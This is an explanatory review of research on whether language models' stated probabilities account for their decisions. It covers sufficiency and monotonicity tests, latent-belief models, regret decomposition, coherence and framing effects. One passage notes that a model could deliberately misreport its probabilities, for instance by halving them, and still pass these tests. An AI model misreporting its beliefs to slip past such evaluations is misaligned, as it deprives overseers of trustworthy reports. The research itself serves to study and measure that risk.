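With two states, ill and healthy, each action $a$ has a single relevant number, $d_a = U(a,\text{ill}) - U(a,\text{healthy})$. With the costs above, this is 1 for treating and −4 for not treating. If $q_a(p)$ is how often the model takes action $a$ when it states probability $p$, the average

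$$m(p) = \sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must never fall as $p$ rises.

To see why, take a lower belief $p$ and a higher one $p'$. At $p$, the agent could have used the choice probabilities it uses at $p'$, but its own were at least as good. The reverse holds at $p'$. Adding the two comparisons cancels the penalties and leaves

$$(p'-p)\,\big(m(p')-m(p)\big) \ge 0$$

So $m(p')$ is at least as high as $m(p)$. If the penalty is strictly convex, $m(p')$ is strictly higher whenever the choice probabilities differ. With more than two states, the general condition is cyclic monotonicity, which applies the same kind of comparison to every closed loop of beliefs.

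The values of $d$ are unknown, so the researchers search for the ones that best fit the choices. They sort the answers into five groups by stated probability and count how often the model took each action in each group. They then scale $d$ to run from 0 to 1 and choose the values that maximize the margin, which is the smallest rise in $m$ between neighbouring groups. Neighbouring groups with identical choices don't count towards the margin.

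Suppose a model can only treat or not treat, and it treats 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of cases in the five groups, ordered from lowest to highest risk. The smallest rise between neighboring groups is 10 percentage points, so the margin is 0.10 and the choices are strictly monotone. If the model treated only 75% of the highest-risk group, the margin would be −0.05 and the choices would violate monotonicity. A margin of zero means that the treatment rate never falls as risk rises, but stays the same between at least two neighboring groups.

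A model that treated 90% of the lowest-risk group and 5% of the highest-risk group could also get a positive margin, because the utilities are unrestricted and some utility function rewards treating low-risk patients and leaving high-risk patients untreated.

A margin of zero can also mean very little. If there are three actions and the model never takes one of them, the search can always reach zero by giving the other two the same value of $d$. If a model withholds treatment from everyone, its decisions never move in the wrong direction.

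### What follows if a model passes both tests

Yamin and colleagues prove that the data satisfy both conditions if and only if there is a near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities and would produce exactly the same pattern of probabilities, actions and outcomes. For this result the penalty need only be convex, not strictly convex, so the agent may have several equally good ways to choose.

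The proof constructs the agent by taking the stated probabilities as its beliefs and copying how often the model chose each action at each probability. Monotonicity ensures that some utilities and some penalty make those choices optimal. Sufficiency ensures that the agent, which uses only the stated probability, chooses each action for as many ill patients as the model did. Without further assumptions about the utilities, monotonicity and sufficiency are therefore the only conditions that can be tested with these data. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) takes up the separate task of estimating which utilities best account for the choices.

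The existence of such an agent doesn't prove that the model is one. Yamin and colleagues compare passing the test to a failed attempt to refute the stated belief and note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

When there are two states, a model can misreport its probabilities and still pass the tests, because the tests use them only to group patients and put them in order. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it acts on. The groups and their order stay the same, so it passes whenever a model that reported its probabilities accurately would. To detect the halving, a researcher would need to know the costs or have other evidence about the belief.

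### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four medical tasks. Two used real records, one on structural heart disease from a New York medical centre and one on diabetes from a US telephone survey. The other two used Bayesian networks, which specify how causes and symptoms depend on one another. A paediatrician had built one for fever and one for crying infants.

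The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, all from 2025 and since superseded. For each task, each model answered five times about each of 200 cases. It gave the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another it answered whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers counted a model as deferring if it answered that it could not make a decision, so the possible actions were a positive diagnosis, a negative diagnosis and deferral. The prompts included no penalties for wrong diagnoses or for deferring.

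All 16 combinations of task and model failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the action adds no information beyond the stated probability, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero. All 16 still failed after the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. The 100-patient example suggests that recalibration didn't help because it gives patients with the same stated probability the same new probability, so it can't separate them.

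The researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict whether each patient had the condition, using either the stated probability alone or the probability and the language model's action. In the 100-patient example, adding the action would reduce the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.17, or 19%. The table gives the improvements for the real models, with an asterisk where the 95% interval is above zero.

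| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4%* | 9.9%* | 22.4%* | 14.6%* |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9%* | −3.5% | 11.1%* |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9%* | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30%* |
| Average | 6.2% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 15.2% |

Only eight of the 16 improvements are clearly above zero, which makes the universal failure on the first measure less convincing. The difference between the two measures may come partly from the repeated questions. The five answers about each patient share the same true condition and often the same action, which could create a link between action and truth that wouldn't hold for new patients. The random forest avoids this problem because the researchers tested its predictions only on patients it wasn't trained on. But it may miss small effects that the first measure can detect.

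How much the stated probabilities leave out depends heavily on the task. For fever, GPT-5's probabilities contained nearly all the information about the patient's condition that its actions did. For heart disease, every model's actions added substantial information beyond its probabilities, and so did Llama's for diabetes. The 5% average for GPT-5 with high reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how much its probabilities leave out on a new task.

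The models did better on monotonicity. The interval for the margin was entirely above zero in nine of the 16 combinations and included zero in six. It was entirely below zero only for Llama on fever, where the violation was small (a margin of −0.011). No model had a clearly positive margin on diabetes.

The margin can't exceed 0.25 when all four steps between the five groups count, because $m$ can rise by at most 1 in total. DeepSeek's margin of 0.19 on heart disease is therefore high, which means its actions followed its stated probabilities closely. But its actions in the same task improved the predictions by 22%, so the stated probabilities left out much of the information in its actions.

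The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities depended on how they would be scored, since a rational agent's belief about a patient shouldn't change with the scoring rule. They told the models that their answers would be scored by squared error and compared those answers with the ones given to the ordinary prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the typical change was about as large as the variation from asking the same question again. Llama's answers typically changed by 0.22, compared with 0.10 when the same question was repeated. Its probabilities are the least reliable of the four models' by both this check and the sufficiency test.

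### Coherence with the laws of probability

A different way to examine stated probabilities is to ask whether they fit together. Suppose a model says that half of a group of patients smoke, that smokers have a 0.5 probability of disease and that non-smokers have a 0.1 probability. The probability for a patient whose smoking status is unknown must then be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. In general,

$$P(\text{ill}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{ill}\mid z)$$

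where $z$ runs over the possible values of the unknown fact. If the model instead says 0.4 when asked directly, its numbers are incoherent.

Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the same four tasks. The models' answers were typically much less coherent than those of a random forest trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this check.

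The two kinds of test can disagree because one compares a stated probability with a decision and the other compares it with other stated probabilities. A doctor who believes 0.4 and acts on it is acting on a sincere belief, even if 0.4 conflicts with the doctor's beliefs about smokers and non-smokers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a model's answers to be coherent before interpreting them as a probability distribution. The appropriate standard depends on the use. Predicting a single choice requires only the probability that choice was based on, but combining several stated probabilities in a calculation, as DeLLMa does, requires them to be coherent.

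Coherent probabilities can also be useless. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. They also stress that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to its "true" beliefs.

One measure of incoherence is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at a model's stated probabilities. For example, one model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 that it would fall in either. A bettor could buy the two bets for a total of 0.7833, sell the combined bet for 0.8167 and keep the difference whatever happened. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase this profit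 tenfold.

How researchers obtain the probabilities also affects how consistent they are. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the probabilities an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave to statements and their negations, which should add up to 1. The sums were off by 0.12 when the model stated the probabilities in words and by 0.29 when the researchers read them from the probabilities of its first output token.

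Some current models are much more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on problems where they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful, from records. Each model gave the probability of an event directly and also the numbers needed to calculate it, all in separate conversations. The stated and calculated probabilities differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

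Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to distinguish unstable answers from persistent contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally incoherent on average. GLM's discrepancies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's persisted. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also had substantial persistent incoherence.

Incoherence is a useful warning of error even when the right answer is unknown. In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors in the direct answer, partly because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But a large discrepancy doesn't show which answer is wrong. On Gemini's most incoherent problems, the direct answer was usually worse, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the calculated answer was worse on average.

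The same difficulty arises when a model revises a probability after new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability that follows from the model's other stated probabilities. Suppose a model's stated probability that a patient has a disease is 0.1, and its stated rates of positive tests are 80% for ill people and 20% for healthy people. After a positive result, its probability of disease should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. Pal and colleagues found that models departed substantially from this rule, and that the models' original probabilities were often better than their revised ones.

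In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having models use evidence. They measured how far each method departed from Bayes' rule, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to the rule, while others seemed to rely on a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

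They conclude that the models' probabilistic view of the world was wrong. If the test in the example is actually positive for only 5% of healthy people, the correct probability after a positive result is 0.64. A model that said 0.6 would contradict its own statement about the test, but it would be much closer to the truth than a model that correctly calculated 0.31 from that statement.

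## Predicting many decisions from one stated probability

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an agent must "know more than they say" when its actions carry information that its stated probabilities leave out. But a model might have a single belief about each patient, act on it, and report it imprecisely. That imprecision alone would make its actions look better informed than its stated probabilities.

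### How noise can look like hidden knowledge

Suppose the 100 patients who all received a stated probability of 0.3 fall into two groups. The model believed the probability of illness was 0.5 for 50 of them and 0.1 for the other 50. Both beliefs were correct, but reporting errors turned every answer into 0.3. The model treats patients when its belief is above the threshold of 0.2, so it treats the first 50, of whom 25 are ill, and leaves the other 50 untreated, of whom 5 are ill. These are the same figures that failed the sufficiency test, yet this model has only one belief about each patient. Its action shows whether that belief was above or below 0.2, so knowing the action corrects part of the reporting error.

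Statisticians know this problem well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated a summer in which ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes their correlation. But when the researchers controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, the correlation fell only from 0.49 to 0.33, and a false link remained in 92% of 10,000 simulations. Larger samples make the mistake more likely, because the remaining link becomes easier to detect. In economics, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, warn that ignoring measurement error may lead researchers to report old effects as new.

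A stated probability is like the heat ratings, and an action is like the ice cream sales. Llama's stated probabilities were noisy, since they varied when Yamin and colleagues repeated a question. Their result that no near-rational agent could believe exactly what the models stated still holds, but the noise undermines the further conclusion that the model has a second, better estimate.

### One belief behind many answers

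Smolin and Wilder handle the noise by asking a model many questions about the same case and inferring the belief that best accounts for all the answers. They call it a latent belief and represent it as a number, $z$, between 0 and 1.

For each yes-or-no question $j$, they assume that

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$ is the logarithm of the odds. The two numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$, and the value of $z$ at that point is its decision threshold for the question.

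The slope $\beta_j$ measures how sharply the model's decisions change around the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the slope is 2, the model answers yes 75% of the time when its belief is 0.3 and 16% of the time when it is 0.1. With a slope of 10, it answers yes more than 99% of the time at 0.3 and almost never at 0.1.

The formula for stated probabilities is different. It assumes that they vary around the latent belief $z$ and equal it on average, which puts $z$ on the same scale as a probability.

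Without these restrictions, a single number could encode any set of answers. For example, 16 yes-or-no answers can be written as the digits of one number, such as 0.1011…, and a complicated enough formula could recover every answer from it. The logit formula can't do this because it has two adjustable numbers per question, and a higher belief must make a yes more likely on every question. If a model based each answer on a different, unrelated feature of the patient, no value of $z$ would predict its answers well.

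Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions, one with more flexible curves and one with a second latent number. The second number could have captured, for example, a tendency to screen older patients whatever their risk. Neither version predicted the answers noticeably better.

### Sixteen questions about each case

The researchers used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read the profile of a real patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease and whether the patient should be screened for it. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden werewolves before the werewolves eliminate them. The model judged whether a player was a werewolf and whether to vote that player out. In the third, the model read the materials of a social-science experiment and predicted which of two conditions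 would produce the higher average response.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked for a probability, one as a number, one as a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a range. Another asked for a decision without further guidance. The remaining 12 set a standard for deciding, expressed as a probability threshold, a ratio of costs or a bet. The researchers matched these three forms to imply the same thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

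They tested nine models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the formulas on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and predicted the probability answers.

The main measure was the concordance index, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases in which the model gave different answers. A score of 0.5 again means chance. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. The researchers dropped any case with an unreadable answer, so some of the weaker models' scores come from a selected set of cases. Only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases remained.

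### New framings and new domains

So far, the observer had seen how the model answered each question in other cases. A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of question the observer has never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all 12 prompts that set a standard:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold that the instructions imply. If $\alpha$ is zero, the model switches from no to yes exactly at $\tau$.

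The researchers fitted this formula on two of the three framings and tested it on the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and costs. They did the same with the three domains, and then changed the framing and the domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation in the answers. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably less accurate. A rule fitted entirely on decisions about patients and experiments can therefore predict a strong model's vote in Werewolf, as long as the model has answered some other questions about the same game.

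The predictions succeed partly because the prompts tell the model how to decide. For example, "screen if the probability is at least 10%" instructs it to estimate a probability and compare it with 10%. All the prompts also asked the model to reason before answering. Good predictions on these prompts show that the model follows the instruction consistently, but they are weaker evidence about how it decides when it isn't told to think in probabilities.

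### How much one number captures

Few users will ask 16 questions to find out what a model believes, so Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the other answers. In the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. For instance, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a concordance of 0.86 from the stated probability would recover 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90%. In weaker models, the stated probability summarized the latent belief less well, and the latent belief was also less useful for predicting the model's actions.

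The researchers also ran the sufficiency test with the latent belief in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the remaining link between decisions and the truth, divided by how common the condition is, averaged less than 5%. By the same measure, the example with 100 patients would score 33%. This fits the idea that much of what looks like hidden knowledge is noise. But the researchers inferred the latent belief from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, so the estimate already included some information from that decision. They also used different tasks and mostly different models from Yamin and colleagues, so the result can't show that noise caused the earlier failures.

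### When the same problem becomes a bet

A high concordance shows that a model's actions track its stated probability, but not that it acts at the right threshold. Suppose a model states a 40% probability of winning a bet that gains two points or loses one, and declines. It should accept, since the bet is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. If the model consistently bets only at 50% or above, its bets are still easy to predict, but a reader who calculated the best choice from the stated probability and payoffs would wrongly predict that it accepts this one.

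Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models. The models' thresholds differed from the instructed ones and shifted with the framing, and the models often had to be more confident to act when the action was a bet. A decision maker who dislikes risk might also hesitate to bet, so Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

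Other kinds of wording still affect capable models. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes scenarios with the probability stated in the prompt. One version of a scenario might mention a 60% chance of success and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of comparisons overall, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In further tests on three of the models, changing the wording produced much more disagreement than repeating the same wording.

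The answer switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of the comparisons. Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain", an answer that Smolin and Wilder's decision prompts didn't offer, so their tests might have missed similar hesitation. The models Zhang and colleagues tested also rated the same action as riskier when the wording emphasised failure. This suggests that framing can change a model's assessment as well as its threshold. Smolin and Wilder's formula can't separate the two, because it assumes one belief per case and attributes every effect of framing to the threshold.

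Framing effects can be much larger in older models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six such models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when a choice was worded in terms of losses rather than gains. Making four cards of extra information available cut the gap from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1, but the gap stayed above 60 points for GPT-4o-mini.

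### Why a fresh conversation may give a different reason

Current models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the reasoning varies between attempts. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single reasoning text is not enough to explain a model's decision. They stop the text at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the results.

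Smolin and Wilder adapted this method to test whether a belief belongs to a model or to one instance of it, meaning the model together with the text of one conversation. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases per domain. For each case, each model wrote five separate texts about how likely the event was, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each text, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

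About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which text came before the answer. For example, this would happen if the average answer varied from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.1, and answers after the same text varied around their average with the same standard deviation. The two variances would be equal, so each would account for half the total.

A second experiment used 20 reasoning texts per case and all 16 prompts after each text. Answers that followed one text generally predicted other answers after the same text better than they predicted answers after a different text, sometimes substantially better. But answers usually had some predictive value across texts, so instances of one model seem to share part of their beliefs.

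A fresh instance asked to explain another instance's decision may reason differently about the same case. Suppose the first instance reaches a probability of 0.35 and recommends treatment because the threshold is 0.2. A fresh instance reads the same patient's record and states 0.15. That may be an honest report of its own assessment, but because it is below the threshold, it would make the first instance's recommendation look like a mistake. Yamin and colleagues used separate conversations to keep the two answers from influencing each other, but this also allows the reasoning to diverge, which may have caused some of the noise in their test.

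With the branching method, a researcher can avoid this problem by copying the reasoning up to just before the decision and asking for the probability there. The answer then reflects the same reasoning without being influenced by the decision. Replaying the text also restores the model's internal information about it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that a model carries such information forward from earlier words to later ones, whether it is writing the text or reading it.

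A fresh instance of the same model might still explain a decision better than a different model would, but the evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from models from other families that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour, but neither learned to do so better than the other model did from the same data.

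### What successful prediction shows about the computation

Whether a latent belief is a real belief depends partly on what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that such a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that capable models have beliefs, at least for the kinds of decision they tested.

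Beckmann and Butlin explain that representationalists also look for something inside the system that stands for the content of the belief and plays the right part in producing behaviour. A model's answers alone can't show whether it has such a representation, which is one reason researchers also examine models' internal activity. Smolin and Wilder leave the dispute open and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

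The same gap matters for explaining a decision. A program could answer 16 questions about kidney disease using a separate rule for each, with every rule adding points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure. Its answers would rise and fall together, so a single latent belief could predict them well, even though the program never calculates a probability and uses it to decide. If a developer changed the rule for stating probabilities, every screening decision would stay the same.

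Philosophers also disagree about what would hold the belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to an entity tied to the thread of a conversation instead of to the abstract model. The branching results make this question matter in practice. Answers from several fresh conversations help predict how a model will usually assess a case, but explaining a particular decision requires the reasoning that came before it.

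## Whether the action follows from the stated probability and the given costs

If the user says how bad each kind of mistake would be, researchers don't have to guess the model's utilities. The model's stated probability then implies a particular action, so they can check each decision separately instead of looking for patterns over hundreds of patients.

### Dividing the loss between the belief and the choice

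Sun and colleagues use this to work out how much of the loss from a bad decision comes from the stated probability and how much from the choice. Let $L(a)$ be the expected loss of action $a$, calculated with the true probability. The best action has the lowest $L$. The implied action is the one that would be best if the stated probability were true. Total regret is how much worse the model's action is than the best one, and it splits into two parts:

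$$\underbrace{L(\text{taken})-L(\text{best})}_{\text{total regret}}=\underbrace{L(\text{implied})-L(\text{best})}_{\text{belief loss}}+\underbrace{L(\text{taken})-L(\text{implied})}_{\text{optimization residual}}$$

The equation always holds because the two $L(\text{implied})$ terms cancel. Belief loss is what a user would lose by following the stated probability. The optimization residual is how much the model's own choice increases or reduces that loss.

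Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is 0.6 and the model states 0.3. Both kinds of mistake cost 5, so the threshold for treatment is 0.5. The model treats the patient even though its stated probability is below the threshold.

| | Expected loss at the true 0.6 | Expected loss at the stated 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 |
| Withhold treatment | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 |

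The model correctly chooses to treat, but its stated probability of 0.3 implies withholding treatment, so that probability can't explain the decision. Belief loss is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, the residual is 2 − 3 = −1, and total regret is 0.

The residual can be negative, unlike belief loss, which is never below zero because no action beats the best one. Sun and colleagues suggest that a negative residual may mean the model used a different belief from the one it reported. A negative residual could also come from a habit, such as treating everyone.

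A model can contradict its stated probabilities and still have an average residual near zero, because residuals can be positive or negative. Suppose a second patient has a true probability of 0.4, and the model again states 0.3 and treats, giving a residual of +1. The two residuals average zero, although both decisions contradict the stated probability. Agreement, the share of decisions that match the implied action, is more useful for judging an explanation.

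Errors can also leave belief loss at zero. If the model had stated 0.9 for the first patient, it would be zero because treatment is the better choice at both 0.9 and 0.6.

### Recent models with and without reasoning

In their main test, Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. The true probability depended only on how many features were present. In separate conversations, each model stated a probability and made decisions under nine pairs of costs, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers divided each regret by the largest possible regret for that pair of costs, so the maximum is 1.

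Several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had zero regret at every threshold with at most one feature when they reasoned before answering. The table shows the averages with three features.

| Model | Belief loss, little or no reasoning | Residual, little or no reasoning | Belief loss, with reasoning | Residual, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
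| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

A model that knew every probability exactly but ignored the costs, acting whenever the probability was above one half, would have a residual of about 0.040. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini had a larger residual than this baseline, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had residuals a little over half the baseline. With reasoning, the residual almost disappeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the costs well with or without reasoning.

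Reasoning improved the stated probabilities much less than it improved the decisions based on them. With five features, it cut GPT-5.4 Mini's residual from 0.043 to zero but raised its belief loss from 0.014 to 0.029. Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning at length, had a residual of −0.010, meaning that, like the model in the worked example, it made slightly better decisions than its stated probabilities implied.

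Some of the belief loss may come from a different assumption about the data rather than a mistake. Nobody told the models that only the number of features mattered, so a model could reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features and report how often the outcome occurred among them. When Sun and colleagues treated that frequency as the correct probability, average total regret in the five-feature test fell by a quarter. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning, it fell from 0.021 to about zero, so the different assumption explained most of the apparent error in that model's probabilities.

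The nine decisions also allow a check that doesn't use the stated probability, because no single probability can explain decisions that switch back and forth as the threshold rises. A model using a probability of 0.45, for example, should act at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4 and hold back from 0.5 upwards, changing its decision only once. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 showed this pattern in every case. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of cases, depending on the number of features, and Qwen 3.6 did so in fewer than half of the cases with three or five features.

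### Keeping the stated probability in view

When a model states a probability in one conversation and makes a decision in another, the two may conflict because the model misapplied the costs or because it reached a different belief the second time. To distinguish these explanations, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in three ways and measured agreement in each.

| How GPT-5.5 made the decision | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
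|---|---|---|
| In a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| In the same conversation, after stating a probability | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| From its stated probability alone, without the evidence | 87.7% | 100% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 applied the costs almost perfectly whenever the conversation included the probability. The few disagreements across separate conversations therefore probably arose because the model formed a slightly different belief in each one. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a model's answers depend partly on the reasoning that precedes them.

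Giving the model its own probability hardly helped when it didn't reason first, so the difficulty seems to lie in applying the costs, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the model disregarded the number they supplied. An agreement of 87% is also less impressive when compared with what a model could achieve by ignoring the costs. If stated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always uses a threshold of one half will choose the action implied by its stated probability and the costs about 78% of the time.

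A model could achieve perfect same-context agreement by stating a probability that doesn't depend on the patient's details and then choosing the action that follows from it. Separate-context agreement is harder to achieve this way, because both answers have to come from those details.

A model's action may also agree with its stated probability because the number reflects the decision. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four non-reasoning models answer a question, report their confidence, and then either commit to the answer or abstain. Reported confidence was more closely related to whether the model committed than to whether it was right. If "90% confident" partly reflects a decision to commit, it will predict the model's action well but be a poor estimate of its accuracy.

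### Training beliefs, decisions and agreement

Sun and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether better probabilities lead to better decisions, or vice versa. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and the highly rewarded ones become more likely. Besides the tables of past cases, they used two more realistic tasks. In one, the model decided whether to issue a hail warning, and in the other, it read a clinical note and decided whether to send a patient for further tests for a respiratory infection.

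The researchers compared four ways of rewarding the model. The first rewarded accurate probabilities, and the second rewarded decisions with low regret. The third used each of these rewards for half of the training examples. In the fourth, the model stated a probability and then made a decision in the same conversation. It earned one reward for an accurate probability and another for a decision that agreed with the stated probability.

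The table shows how much each kind of training reduced regret, so higher numbers are better. "Separate" and "same" refer to whether the model decided in a separate conversation or in the one where it had already stated its probability.

| Reward | Hail: belief loss | Hail: total, separate | Hail: total, same | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: total, separate | Clinical: total, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
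| Accurate probabilities | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Good decisions | 0.020 | 0.184 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.180 | 0.073 |
| Half of each | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.123 | 0.069 | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Accuracy, then agreement | 0.136 | 0.008 | 0.122 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.114 |

Rewarding good decisions greatly reduced regret in separate conversations, but only about a tenth of the improvement on the hail task came from better stated probabilities. Agreement on that task fell by 12 percentage points, so the model made better decisions partly by departing from what its stated probabilities implied. Sun and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut that bypasses the explicit probability. On the clinical task, agreement rose by 18 points, so this training doesn't always make a model's stated probabilities a worse guide to its decisions.

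Rewarding accurate probabilities had the opposite effect, greatly improving the probabilities but only slightly improving decisions made in separate conversations. Someone who saw a trained model's well-informed probability beside a decision it had made separately could easily assume that the probability had led to the decision.

Rewarding agreement worked much better on these two tasks when the model made its decision in the same conversation as its stated probability. It was then the best of the four on the clinical task and practically tied for best on the hail task. In separate conversations, it hardly reduced regret on the hail task, and agreement fell by 33 points. This is probably because the model's stated probabilities had changed but the decisions it made in separate conversations had not.

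The results vary more than the table shows. On the tables of past cases, agreement training worked about equally well in both formats. It reduced regret more in separate conversations than in the same conversation when Sun and colleagues trained on only four of the nine thresholds. When they repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, agreement training slightly increased total regret on the hail task in both formats. The gains in the two formats are also hard to compare because the untrained Qwen model already made better decisions in the same-conversation format, so it had less room to improve there.

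### Exam questions, bets and coding contracts

Three other studies ask whether models act on their stated confidence, and they appear to disagree. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models exam questions under a simple scoring rule. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$ points. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected score of $c-\lambda(1-c)$, so it is worthwhile only if

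$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10, and 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Wang and colleagues found that at penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that matched stated confidence ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

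When Qwen3-Next, a reasoning model, made decisions that contradicted its confidence, the confidence was on average only about 5 percentage points from the threshold. The average gap for GPT-5-nano was about 46 points. Even small gaps matter when penalties are high. At a penalty of 100, answering with a confidence of 0.94 has an expected score of about −5.

Wang and colleagues then applied the scoring rule's threshold to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain. This improved every model's score on the hard questions, and they conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but failed to act on it. However, all ten models still scored below the zero they would have gotten by abstaining from every question. Their stated confidence was also far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average confidence of 0.89 and a calibration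 error of 0.50. The models clearly didn't follow the rule, but they had much less useful information about their uncertainty on these questions than the conclusion suggests.
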